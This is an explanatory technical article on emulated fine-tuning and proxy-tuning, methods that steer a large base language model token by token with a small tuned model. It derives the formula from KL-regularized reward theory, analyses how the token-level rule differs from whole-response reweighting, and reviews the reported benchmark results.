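# Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning: token-by-token steering as an approximation of reweighting whole responses

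## How a small tuned model can steer a large untuned one

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning are methods for making a large language model behave as if it had been fine-tuned, without changing its parameters. Before the large model generates each token, both methods compare the predictions of a small fine-tuned model with those of the same small model before fine-tuning, and shift the large model's predictions by the difference. A group at Stanford University published emulated fine-tuning in October 2023. Proxy-tuning, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, followed in 2024.

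The practical reasons to steer a large model instead of tuning it are cost and access. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters takes hardware that many researchers lack, and some companies keep their models' parameters private. A model with 7 billion parameters is much cheaper to tune, and for many purposes someone has already released a tuned one.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first computes a score for each token, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

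Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding the same number, such as 10, to all four logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when each exponential is divided by their sum.

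To produce text, a program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token, here "all". Under sampling, it picks at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about one time in three. Before the softmax, the program divides the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

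A language model's next-token probabilities determine the probability of any longer string. As *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the probability of a string is the probability of its first token times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. A language model therefore also defines a distribution over whole responses. The theory behind emulated fine-tuning concerns whole responses, but the computation works one token at a time.

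Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but often fails to answer questions. Developers next train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, and then on human preferences between responses, to produce a tuned model, the kind people use as a chatbot. Here, "fine-tuning" means both of these later stages. Meta's Llama 2 family, which both groups used, has base and chat versions at several sizes, including 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

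The steering uses a large base model B, a small base model s and a small tuned model t. Each letter also stands for its model's probabilities. B(v | h) is the probability that the large base model assigns to token v after the text so far, h, and B(y | x) is the probability it assigns to a whole response y to a prompt x. The standard of comparison is the directly tuned model, the large model after its own fine-tuning, which the other three together should imitate.

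### Two formulas for one rule

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, state their method in logits. Writing ℓ for a model's logit, the proxy-tuned probability of the next token is

softmax [ ℓ_B(v | h) + ℓ_t(v | h) − ℓ_s(v | h) ].

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, state theirs in probabilities:

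B(v | h) · t(v | h) / s(v | h), divided by Z(h),

where Z(h), the local normalizer, is the sum of B·t/s over the vocabulary after the text h. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

These are the same rule. Taking the logarithm of the softmax shows that a model's logit for a token equals the log-probability of that token plus a constant, and the constant depends on the text so far but not on the token. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, write this step out for a closely related method, which suppresses a large model's knowledge of events after a chosen date. Substituting into the proxy-tuning formula gives

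ℓ_B + ℓ_t − ℓ_s = log B + log t − log s + (a constant for this h).

The constant adds the same amount to every token's score, so the softmax cancels it, just as it would cancel the extra 10 in the textbook example. The resulting probabilities are proportional to B·t/s. Both methods use this token-level rule, which requires one run of the large model and two runs of small ones for each new token. The three models must have the same vocabulary, since the rule combines their scores token by token, but they need not belong to the same family.

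Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding in their main instruction-following tests, whereas Mitchell and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. Liu and colleagues used the formula as a substitute for tuning a large model that needs less compute. Mitchell and colleagues mainly used it to separate the gains from larger pretraining from the gains from larger fine-tuning, so they ran it in both directions. Up-scaling applies a small model's tuning to a large base model. Down-scaling applies a large model's tuning to a small base model, which has little use outside research because anyone able to do it already has the large tuned model.

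The equation is older than either method. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used it to control one attribute of a text, such as its toxicity or sentiment. (Alisa Liu is also the first author of the proxy-tuning paper, which credits a 2019 paper on machine translation with briefly exploring the idea.) DExperts adds to the base model's logits a multiple, α, of the difference between the logits of an "expert" tuned on desirable text and those of an "anti-expert" tuned on undesirable text. In one experiment, small models steered a larger one away from toxic text just as well as large models did. With GPT-2 Large as the base model and α set to 2, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 0.52 to 0.13 when the expert and anti-expert were as large as the base model, and to 0.12 when they were the smallest size of GPT-2.

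Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning change DExperts in two ways. They use the small model before tuning as the anti-expert, so that the difference between the two small models measures the effect of tuning, and they set α to 1 in the main experiments. In the 2024 conference version of their paper, Mitchell and colleagues name DExperts as the most similar earlier work. Liu and colleagues note that emulated fine-tuning and their own method both use the DExperts equation.

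### Two ways to read the formula

In logarithms the rule is a sum of three terms, and one can bracket it in two ways:

log B + (log t − log s)

log t + (log B − log s).

The first reading starts from the large base model and adds a tuning shift, the log-ratio in brackets. This is positive for tokens that tuning made more probable in the small model and negative for those it made less probable. The second reading starts from the small tuned model and adds a scale shift, the difference that larger-scale pretraining makes. Liu and colleagues compare the scale shift to contrastive decoding, an earlier technique that improves a large model's text by subtracting a small model's log-probabilities.

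Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the rule with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Their small tuned model puts its probability on places, as the question requires, but does not favor the correct one. The small base model spreads its probability over his birth year and both candidate places. The large base model has the facts right but also puts probability on the year, which the question does not ask for. The figures below are invented to fit this pattern, with only three possible next tokens.

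| Next token | s | t | t/s | B | B·t/s | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 (the right year) | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Paris (the right city) | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.6 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| A wrong city | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.6 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Tuning cut the small model's probability for the year to a tenth and raised both cities by the same factor. Multiplying the large base model's probabilities by these ratios nearly removes the year and preserves the large model's strong preference for Paris over the wrong city. The products add up to 0.85, the local normalizer, and dividing by it gives the last column. The second reading gives the same numbers. The ratio B/s is 1.5 for Paris and about 0.17 for the wrong city, so the scale shift breaks the small tuned model's tie between the two. The combined distribution puts 85% on Paris, which neither the small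 tuned model nor the large base model does alone.

Measurements on real text partly support each reading. Liu and colleagues measured how much proxy-tuning raised the probability of the token it chose in arithmetic word problems, relative to the untuned model with 13 billion parameters. The average rise was 0.131 on the left-hand side of equations, which sets up the calculation, and 0.056 on the right-hand side, which gives the result. This is consistent with tuning changing how a model works out an answer more than it changes the model's facts. Mitchell and colleagues instead compared the up-scaled model with the small tuned model alone. The two nearly agreed at most tokens and differed sharply at a few. In a response about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of the large differences was at the number of calories.

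The second reading also shows a weakness in the rule. When the small base model gives a token almost no probability, B/s can become very large, and the rule may promote a token that none of the models predicts well. Mitchell and colleagues raise this problem.

### Fine-tuning as the pursuit of a reward

Liu and colleagues justify the formula by intuition and test it on benchmarks. Mitchell and colleagues derive it from a theory of what fine-tuning does, which starts with a reward r(x, y), a number measuring how good the response y is for the prompt x.

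Simply maximizing the expected reward would ruin a language model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best model under that goal gives all its probability to the single highest-scoring response, or divides it among several that tie, however good the alternatives are. Developers who tune models by reinforcement learning therefore add a penalty for moving away from the base model, and they measure the movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute the KL divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q, one takes the logarithm of p/q for each outcome and averages it over outcomes drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the small base model s, tuning then means finding the distribution p over responses that maximizes

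(expected reward under p) − β · KL(p ‖ s),

where β sets the price of departing from s.

This problem has an exact solution:

p(y | x) = s(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

with Z(x) the sum of the numerator over all possible responses. The best tuned model is the base model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If one response scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of about 2.7 when β is 1, and of about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of it. Writing out the KL term and collecting the logarithms turns the objective into β·log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of p from the solution above. The first part does not depend on p, so the best choice is the one that brings the divergence to zero, and only the solution itself does that. Korbak and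 colleagues read the result as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the exponential factor as the evidence.

The equation also runs backwards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log [ p(y | x) / s(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. Rewards that differ only by such a term lead to the same optimal model, so we can set it to zero. Replacing p with the actual tuned model t then gives the reward β(log t − log s), for which t is the exact optimum. This is the tuned model's implicit reward. Mitchell and colleagues set β to 1, since β cancels when the implicit reward is substituted back into the solution.

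Any tuned model has an implicit reward in this sense, however its developers trained it. Some of the models that Mitchell and colleagues used, such as Vicuna, came from supervised training on conversations, with no reward anywhere in the process. This generality makes the theory widely applicable, but it also means that the identity holds by construction and predicts nothing about a second model. The substantive assumption comes next, when Mitchell and colleagues take the implicit reward of the small tuned model and ask what the large base model would become if someone tuned it for that same reward. The solution above, with B in place of s as the starting model, gives the answer:

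B(y | x) · t(y | x) / s(y | x), divided by its sum over all responses.

This is the sequence-level distribution. If B and s are the same model, they cancel and leave t. If B is larger, the formula describes the ideal result of tuning B for the small model's reward, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that tuning B directly would have optimized that reward.

### From whole responses to single tokens

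The sum in that last formula has too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^450 strings of 100 tokens, and the sum covers strings of every length. Mitchell and colleagues therefore apply B·t/s to each next token and normalize over the vocabulary at every step, which they describe as an approximation to the intractable sum. This is the token-level rule, and in general it does not sample responses with the probabilities the theory prescribes.

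Korbak and colleagues divide aligning a language model into choosing a target distribution and finding a way to sample from it. On their account, either step can fail while the other succeeds. A model steered by the token-level rule still scores below the directly tuned model on a number of tests. If normalizing at every token causes this gap, sampling B·t/s more faithfully over whole responses should close it. If instead the small models' reward is a poor guide for the large one, faithful sampling would only reproduce the wrong target more exactly. The gap alone therefore doesn't show how much it matters that the methods reweight tokens while the theory reweights whole responses.

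## What is sampled exactly and what is approximated

The token-level rule and the sequence-level distribution start from the same score for a response, B·t/s. They differ only because the token-level rule normalizes at each token instead of once over all responses.

### The exact relation

Take a response y of n tokens, counting the marker that ends it, and let hᵢ stand for the prompt and everything before token yᵢ. The token-level rule chooses yᵢ with probability B·t/s divided by Z(hᵢ), and the probability of the whole response is the product of these n probabilities. Within that product, the large base model's token probabilities multiply to B(y | x), and those of the small models to t(y | x) and s(y | x). This gives

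P_tok(y | x) = [ B(y | x) · t(y | x) / s(y | x) ] / [ Z(h₁) · Z(h₂) ··· Z(hₙ) ].

The sequence-level distribution has the same numerator, divided by a single constant C(x), the sum of B·t/s over all responses to the prompt:

P_seq(y | x) = [ B(y | x) · t(y | x) / s(y | x) ] / C(x).

Dividing the second equation by the first leaves

P_seq(y | x) = P_tok(y | x) · Z(h₁) ··· Z(hₙ) / C(x).

The relation is exact for any three models with a common vocabulary, as long as C(x) is finite, which capping the response length guarantees. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses the same identity to combine several tuned models and predict the result of training on a new reward. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) proves the identity for weighted products of models.

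Since P_seq sums to one over all responses, C(x) equals the average product of normalizers over responses sampled from the token-level rule. A response is more probable under the sequence-level distribution than under the token-level rule if its own product of normalizers is above this average, and less probable if it is below.

The same fact gives the distance between the distributions. The KL divergence of the token-level rule from the sequence-level distribution is

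KL(P_tok ‖ P_seq) = log C(x) − average of [ log Z(h₁) + ··· + log Z(hₙ) ],

where the average runs over responses that the rule generates. This is the logarithm of an average minus the average of a logarithm. It is zero when the product of normalizers is the same for every response and positive otherwise. When the product varies only a little, the divergence is about half the variance of its logarithm. The size of the normalizers therefore doesn't matter by itself, only how much their product differs from one response to another.

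A program that samples with the token-level rule already has everything it needs to compute Z(h). Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, make this point about a broader family of methods, in which the product of local normalizers is the weight that corrects each sample. There is one trap in the arithmetic. The proxy-tuning formula works with raw logits, and the sum of exponentials inside its softmax is not Z(h), because each model's logits contain an arbitrary constant. Writing lse for the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over the vocabulary, the correct value is

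log Z(h) = lse(ℓ_B + ℓ_t − ℓ_s) − lse(ℓ_B) − lse(ℓ_t) + lse(ℓ_s).

The last three terms don't affect the choice of the next token, so a program can skip them when it only generates text, but must include them when it compares whole responses.

### Agreement between tuning and scale

We can rewrite the normalizer to show when it is large. Multiplying and dividing by s gives

Z(h) = sum over v of s(v | h) · [ t(v | h) / s(v | h) ] · [ B(v | h) / s(v | h) ],

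which is the average of the product of two ratios when the small base model picks the token. Each ratio on its own averages to exactly one under s, since s·(t/s) is just t, and t adds up to one over the vocabulary. The same holds for B/s. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

Z(h) = 1 + Cov_s( t/s, B/s ).

The ratio t/s is the effect of tuning, and B/s is the effect of scale. The normalizer is above one when tuning and scale raise the probability of the same tokens, and below one when tuning raises the tokens that scale lowers. In the table about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, it was below one because tuning lowered the probability of the year 1955 while scale raised it, and this outweighed the effect of Paris, which tuning and scale changed in the same direction.

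Whole-response weighting multiplies these normalizers along the response, so it favors paths on which tuning and scale keep agreeing. The token-level rule uses agreement to choose among the tokens at one step, which is how Paris gets a higher probability than the wrong city. It then divides by Z(h), so how well tuning and scale agreed at that step doesn't affect the comparison between paths.

*Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* uses Hölder's inequality to prove that every normalizer is at most one when a mixture's weights are all positive and add up to one. The bound fails for B·t/s because the small base model's exponent is −1, even though the exponents also add up to one.

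Z(h) must be close to one wherever tuning, or scale, hardly changed the small base model's predictions, because a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. But Z(h) can be far from one even where steering changes little. Suppose the small tuned model is almost certain that the next token is "Paris", the large base model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and the small base model gives it 0.3. The rule then picks "Paris" almost every time, just as the small tuned model would alone, yet Z(h) is about 3. At the many tokens where Mitchell and colleagues saw steering change little, the normalizers could therefore still be large or small, and could still differ between responses.

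### The look-ahead term

Sampling from the sequence-level distribution one token at a time is possible in principle, and working out how reveals what the token-level rule lacks. Take all the responses that begin with the text h and add up their sequence-level probabilities. Each response's score is a factor for h, which they share, times a factor for the rest. The sum is

P_seq(h | x) = [ B(h | x) · t(h | x) / s(h | x) ] · L(h) / C(x).

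Here L(h) is the look-ahead term, the average product of all the remaining t/s ratios when the large base model continues from h. It equals one when the response is complete. Dividing the probability of h followed by v by the probability of h gives the true next-token rule:

P_seq(v | h) = B(v | h) · [ t(v | h) / s(v | h) ] · L(hv) / L(h).

*GIST* (2026), a paper on selecting training data for reinforcement learning, uses the same sum over completions to derive the next-token probabilities for any KL-regularized target. Dividing by L(h) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The token-level rule leaves out the factor L(hv), so it gives the right next-token probabilities after h only if L(hv) is the same for every token v that could come next.

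Computing L(hv) for each candidate token would mean summing over every way the large base model might finish the response. Loula and colleagues call the corresponding quantity in their setting the expected future potential. They show that decoding one token at a time is exact when the score for an unfinished text equals this quantity, and note that computing it exactly is typically intractable.

If the small base model wrote the rest of the response, the look-ahead term would be one whatever text came before, because t/s averages to one under s over whole continuations as well as over single tokens. The term can differ from one when a different model writes the continuation. Over whole continuations, it is again one plus a covariance between the effect of tuning and the effect of scale.

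### A two-token example

Suppose every response consists of a color, "red" or "blue", followed by a shape, "circle" or "square". All three models give each color a probability of 0.5. The small base model also gives each shape 0.5 after either color. The small tuned model gives "circle" 0.9 after "red" and "square" 0.9 after "blue". The large base model gives "circle" 0.9 after either color.

Tuning did not change the first-token probabilities, so B·t/s is 0.5 for each color and the normalizer is 1. The token-level rule therefore picks "red" half the time. After "red", B·t/s is 0.9 · 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.62 for "circle" and 0.1 · 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.02 for "square", and the normalizer is 1.64. After "blue", B·t/s is 0.9 · 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.18 for either shape, and the normalizer is 0.36.

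| Response | s | t | B | B·t/s | Token-level rule | Product of normalizers | Sequence-level distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.494 | 1.64 | 0.81 |
| red square | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 1.64 | 0.01 |
| blue circle | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.250 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| blue square | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.250 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

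The scores B·t/s happen to add up to one, so C(x) is 1 and the scores are the sequence-level probabilities. Multiplying the token-level column by the product of normalizers gives the same values. The sequence-level distribution picks "red" with probability 0.82, because after "red" the large base model and the tuning both favor "circle". After "blue" they favor different shapes, so the response ends with either a shape that tuning made less likely or one to which the large base model gives a low probability. The t/s ratios for the first token are both 1, so they don't reflect this difference between "red" and "blue".

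The KL divergence of the token-level rule from the sequence-level distribution is about 0.26 nats. All of it comes from the first token, because the two agree on the last token of a response.

Hamidieh and colleagues state that in KL-regularized training, a distribution's net score (its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model) falls short of the best possible by β times its KL divergence from the optimum. Here β is 1 and the reward is the small pair's log-ratio. The large base model has an average reward of −0.51 and no penalty, so its net score is −0.51. The token-level rule has an average reward of 0.03 and a penalty of 0.29, for a net score of −0.26. The sequence-level distribution has an average reward of 0.37 and a penalty of 0.37, for a net score of 0. The token-level rule therefore achieves about half of the available improvement over the base model.

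The divergence can grow with response length. If a response consisted of ten such pairs, each with the same probabilities regardless of the pairs before it, the divergence would be ten times as large, about 2.6 nats. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* for two common ways of removing unlikely tokens: top-k sampling, which keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens up to a total probability p. They show that, for some language models, the divergence between normalizing at each step and normalizing once grows at least in proportion to the maximum length. Real normalizers needn't behave this way, and Hamidieh and colleagues have measured the divergence for their own mixtures.

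A large divergence would not by itself make the token-level samples worse. Gareev and colleagues sampled text from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and used MAUVE, an automatic measure, to score its similarity to human writing. Text from the globally normalized distribution scored lower in most configurations. Their target was an ordinary language model with its unlikely tokens removed, which nobody had derived as the optimum for any reward, so the result doesn't transfer directly to B·t/s. But it does show that global normalization doesn't always give better text.

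### The log-ratio as an advantage

Reinforcement learning has a vocabulary for what the look-ahead term measures. The value of an unfinished text is the best net score that a model can expect from it, counting future reward minus the penalty for departing from the base model. The advantage of a token is the improvement that choosing it brings over the position before. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that a tuned model's log-ratio for a token is an advantage. With β set to 1,

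log t(v | h) − log s(v | h) = (reward for v) + V(hv) − V(h),

where V is the value. In preference training the reward usually arrives only when the response is complete. Every log-ratio before the last token is then purely a change in value, a forecast of how the response will turn out.

The forecasts can be quite specific. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tuned a model on preferences between whole summaries, then gave it two summaries of a post about a salary negotiation, one of which they had altered to include a wrong salary and a wrong job level. The log-ratios were low at the two errors and changed little at the other tokens, although the training data did not label individual words as good or bad. They present this as a qualitative example.

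They then apply the result to emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning, which, on this reading, weight the large base model's predictions by the small model's advantage. However, the value in the formula is the net score that the small tuned model would obtain if it finished the response itself. In both methods, the small model supplies this forecast, but the steered large model writes the response.

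The size of the resulting error is exactly the look-ahead term. Take the small pair's log-ratio for the whole response as the reward, paid at the end. The value of the text h, for a model that starts from the small base model, is then

V_s(h) = log t(h | x) − log s(h | x).

For one that starts from the large base model, it is

V_B(h) = log t(h | x) − log s(h | x) + log L(h).

In the example, the small tuned model would do equally well after either color because it would usually finish with the matching shape, and V_s is 0 after both. For the large model, V_B is 0.49 after "red" and −1.02 after "blue".

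In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) rely on the same forecasts when they use a small pair's log-ratio to compare a large model's unfinished responses. They acknowledge that the large model's search may not achieve the value the log-ratio predicts, but argue that the log-ratio still approximates how good an unfinished response is in the long run. That argument is strongest when the small and large models would finish the response similarly.

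Splitting the reward into one log-ratio per token does not change the sequence-level target, because the log-ratios add up to the same total for the response. A model that planned ahead to maximize that total, minus the KL penalty, would arrive at the sequence-level distribution. The token-level rule exactly solves a narrower problem. At each step, it maximizes the expected log-ratio of the next token, minus the KL penalty for that token, as if the response ended there. The maximum of this one-token objective is log Z(h). Mitchell and colleagues compare their approximation to a "temporally greedy" one in work on preference learning.

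### When the two distributions coincide

The identity between the distributions shows when the approximation costs nothing. They coincide exactly when the product of normalizers is the same for every possible response. Several familiar cases meet this condition:

- The large base model and the small base model are the same model, and the log-ratio has its normal strength of 1. Every normalizer is then one, and both distributions equal the small tuned model.
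- Tuning left the small model unchanged. Then t/s is one everywhere, and both distributions equal the large base model.
- Every response is a single token, so there is nothing to look ahead to. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) restates emulated fine-tuning for classifiers, where each response is one of a fixed set of labels and a program can add up the scores of all the labels. On tests with one-token answers, any shortfall must therefore have another cause.
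- The effects of tuning and scale have zero covariance after every text. Every normalizer is then one, even if both effects are large.

Hamidieh and colleagues note that the two distributions are similar in special cases where the normalizers don't depend on the generated text. However, they can still differ when responses vary in length. If Z(h) is 1.05 after every text, the product of normalizers is about 131 for a 100-token response and about 11 for a 50-token one. The sequence-level distribution then favors the longer response by a factor of more than 11 relative to the token-level rule. With a normalizer of 0.95, it would favor the shorter one by a factor of about 13. A slight but steady agreement or conflict between tuning and scale can thus change response length.

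*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies a single model before and after tuning. It varies the strength α of the log-ratio by sampling each token in proportion to s·(t/s)^α, where s and t are the token's probabilities under the untuned and tuned models. Applied to whole responses, the same formula gives the exact optimum of training with the KL penalty β/α in place of β, so one tuned model could stand in for a series of training runs. Applied token by token, it is exact at α = 0, where it gives the untuned model, and at α = 1, where it gives the tuned one. At other strengths it is an approximation, because the average of t/s under s is always one, but the average of (t/s)^α depends on how much tuning changed the predictions at that step.

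In the two-token example, tuning moved the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, so the normalizer at α = 2 is 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64. Where tuning changed nothing, the normalizer is 1. If a first token with even odds led to one situation or the other, the sequence-level distribution would give the path that tuning had changed a probability of 0.62. At α = 0.5 the normalizers are 0.89 and 1, and that probability is 0.47. The token-level rule gives the path a probability of 0.5 at every strength. The sequence-level distribution thus favors paths on which tuning changed a lot when α is above 1, and paths on which it changed little when α is between 0 and 1.

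Liu, Guo and colleagues didn't expect the token-level version to match retrained models perfectly, but the two behaved much alike in their tests. In one test, the reward depended only on whether a summary's length fell between 40 and 50, and the two produced similar distributions of lengths. In another, a language model judged summaries of Reddit posts, and the win rates of the two generally agreed at strengths from 0.5 to 10. These results are encouraging for the approximation when the base models are equal. However, win rates are a coarse comparison, and tests with equal base models can't include cases where the effects of scale and tuning conflict.

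### Greedy decoding and faster sampling

Under greedy decoding, which Liu and colleagues used in their main tests, the normalizer Z(h) doesn't affect which token is chosen, because it divides every candidate token's score by the same number. The look-ahead term still matters, because choosing the token with the highest B·t/s at each step may not produce the response with the highest B·t/s overall.

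Greedy decoding can miss the most probable response under the sequence-level distribution. Suppose the large base model in the example instead gives "blue" a probability of 0.51 and "red" 0.49. Greedy decoding then starts with "blue", after which the two shapes tie, and produces a response with a sequence-level probability of 0.09. The response "red circle" has a probability of 0.80. Beam search, which keeps several unfinished responses and compares their total scores, could find "red circle" by summing log B + log t − log s over the tokens without normalizing. With normalized token-level probabilities, it would instead search for the most probable response under the token-level rule, which can be different.

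Finding the most probable response is also a different goal from sampling. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues searched for probable summaries from a single tuned model. A beam of five raised the model's win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 percent over the standard version, but wider beams produced much longer summaries and lower win rates. A greedy response that scores below the highest B·t/s score is therefore not necessarily worse.

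Mitchell and colleagues also describe a faster way to sample, adapted from speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them together. Here the small tuned model proposes a block of tokens, and the large and small base models process the whole block at once to get the token-level probabilities at each position. The program keeps the proposed tokens up to the first disagreement and continues from there. With blocks of eight tokens, the speed on everyday questions rose from 6.0 to 13.8 tokens per second. Mitchell and colleagues report that the samples are identical to those of ordinary generation, which here means generation with the token-level rule. The check at each position uses the same locally normalized probabilities, so the faster method brings the output no closer to the sequence-level distribution.

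### Separating the two gaps

The tests of both methods compare the token-level rule with the directly tuned model, and the sequence-level distribution lies outside that comparison. Including it divides the comparison in two. The approximation gap is the difference between the token-level rule and the sequence-level distribution, and the transfer gap is the difference between the sequence-level distribution and the directly tuned model. If D is the directly tuned model, then for any response

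log P_tok − log D = ( log P_tok − log P_seq ) + ( log P_seq − log D ).

The first bracket equals log C(x) minus the sum of the logarithms of the normalizers, so it depends only on B, s and t. Substituting the definition of P_seq into the second bracket gives

( log t − log s ) − ( log D − log B ) − log C(x).

The transfer gap is the small pair's implicit reward minus the large pair's, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. It therefore measures whether tuning taught the small and large models to favor the same responses. Changing the sampling method cannot affect it.

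The transfer gap is zero if three assumptions hold. First, tuning the large model must optimize the small pair's implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Second, it must use the KL penalty that the formula assumes, measured from the large base model. If the penalty were twice as strong, the correct target would multiply the log-ratio by one half. Third, training must reach the optimum among all possible distributions over responses. Hamidieh and colleagues list similar assumptions for their own method and point out that reinforcement learning in practice may use no KL penalty and may stop before it converges.

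A result of theirs bounds the error when the first assumption holds only roughly. If the small pair's implicit reward and the reward for the large model differ by at most ε on every response, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, then the KL divergence of the sequence-level distribution from the ideal tuned model is at most ε²/(2β²). With ε = 0.5 and β = 1, the bound is 0.125 nats. The condition is hard to meet because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and a consistent error of 0.01 per token adds up to 3 over a 300-token response. The bound also applies only to the sequence-level distribution, so it does not cover samples from the token-level rule.

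The two gaps can have opposite signs, in which case removing one makes the total larger. Suppose that the small tuned model in the color example and a directly tuned large model learned exactly the same probabilities from supervised training on the same responses. The large model would then produce "red circle" and "blue square" 45 percent of the time each. The KL divergence of this directly tuned model is 0.25 nats from the token-level rule and 0.51 from the sequence-level distribution, so sampling B·t/s exactly over whole responses would double the divergence from the model that both methods are meant to imitate.

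## The reported gaps in helpfulness and factuality

Both research groups summarize their results as the share of a gap that steering closes. Mitchell and colleagues report nearly 70% for factuality, and Liu and colleagues report an average of 88% over five benchmark scores. The second figure is higher partly because the groups measure from different starting points. Mitchell and colleagues measure the gap from the small tuned model to the large tuned one, while Liu and colleagues start from the large base model, which can barely follow instructions.

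### Scaling pretraining and fine-tuning separately

Mitchell and colleagues tested three model families to separate the effects of scaling up pretraining from those of scaling up fine-tuning. They used Llama-2 base and chat models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (7B and 70B), and Falcon base and chat models at 7B and 180B. For Llama-1, they used base models at 7B and 65B, and Vicuna models at 7B and 33B. Vicuna is a version of Llama-1 fine-tuned on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT.

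The comparison in each family covered the small tuned model, the large tuned model, an up-scaled model (small-scale tuning on the large base model) and a down-scaled model (large-scale tuning on the small base model). All four answered 256 prompts from Anthropic-HH, a set of everyday requests such as film recommendations or help with home maintenance. They also answered 256 short questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of science, history and daily life. Responses were sampled at temperature 1, with no cutoff for unlikely tokens.

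GPT-4 judged the responses. For factuality, it counted the factual errors in each one. For helpfulness, it estimated the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied. Mitchell and colleagues then put each score on a common scale:

(score − small tuned model's score) / (large tuned model's score − small tuned model's score).

This scale puts the small tuned model at 0 and the large tuned model at 1. If the small model made 0.50 errors per response and the large one made 0.30, a steered model that made 0.36 would be at 0.7.

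On average across the three model families and both sets of prompts, up-scaling recovered nearly 70% of the gain in factuality and a smaller share of the gain in helpfulness. Down-scaling recovered more of the gain in helpfulness than in factuality. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that pretraining at a larger scale mainly adds knowledge, while fine-tuning at a larger scale mainly makes responses more useful.

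The scale makes different families comparable but doesn't show how large the differences are. In a side experiment on suppressing unlikely tokens, the ordinary up-scaled Llama-2 model made 0.30 errors per prompt, so no other model could have beaten it by more than 0.30. The Llama-1 comparison may make up-scaling look better than it is, because there was no Vicuna to match the 65B base model. The model at 1 instead has 33 billion parameters, about half as many as the base model used for up-scaling. For Falcon, the 180B models ran at reduced numerical precision in the down-scaling test, which may have made their responses worse.

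In a safety experiment, Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7B Llama-2 model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed the two log-ratios in varying proportions. Changing the proportions shifted the responses smoothly between the two goals. Applying the mixture to the 70B base model gave more helpfulness for the same rate of harmful responses. They tuned only 7B models for this test, so it doesn't show how close steering came to a 70B model with the same tuning.

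### How reliable the GPT-4 judge was

All these results depend on GPT-4's ability to find factual errors. To check it, Mitchell and colleagues had paid human raters also count the errors in 100 ELI5 responses from a 40-billion-parameter Falcon model. They then reduced each count to whether the response contained any error. GPT-4 and the raters agreed on 61% of the responses.

That is not much above chance. Mitchell and colleagues chose this model because GPT-4 found errors in about half of its responses, so labels assigned without reading the responses would match GPT-4's about half the time. They then determined the correct label for 30 of the disagreements, and GPT-4 was right in 77% of them, with a standard error of 7.8 percentage points. If that rate holds for all the disagreements, GPT-4 labeled at most 91% of the responses correctly and the human raters at most 70%. The true figures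 could be lower because GPT-4 and the raters could both have been wrong where they agreed.

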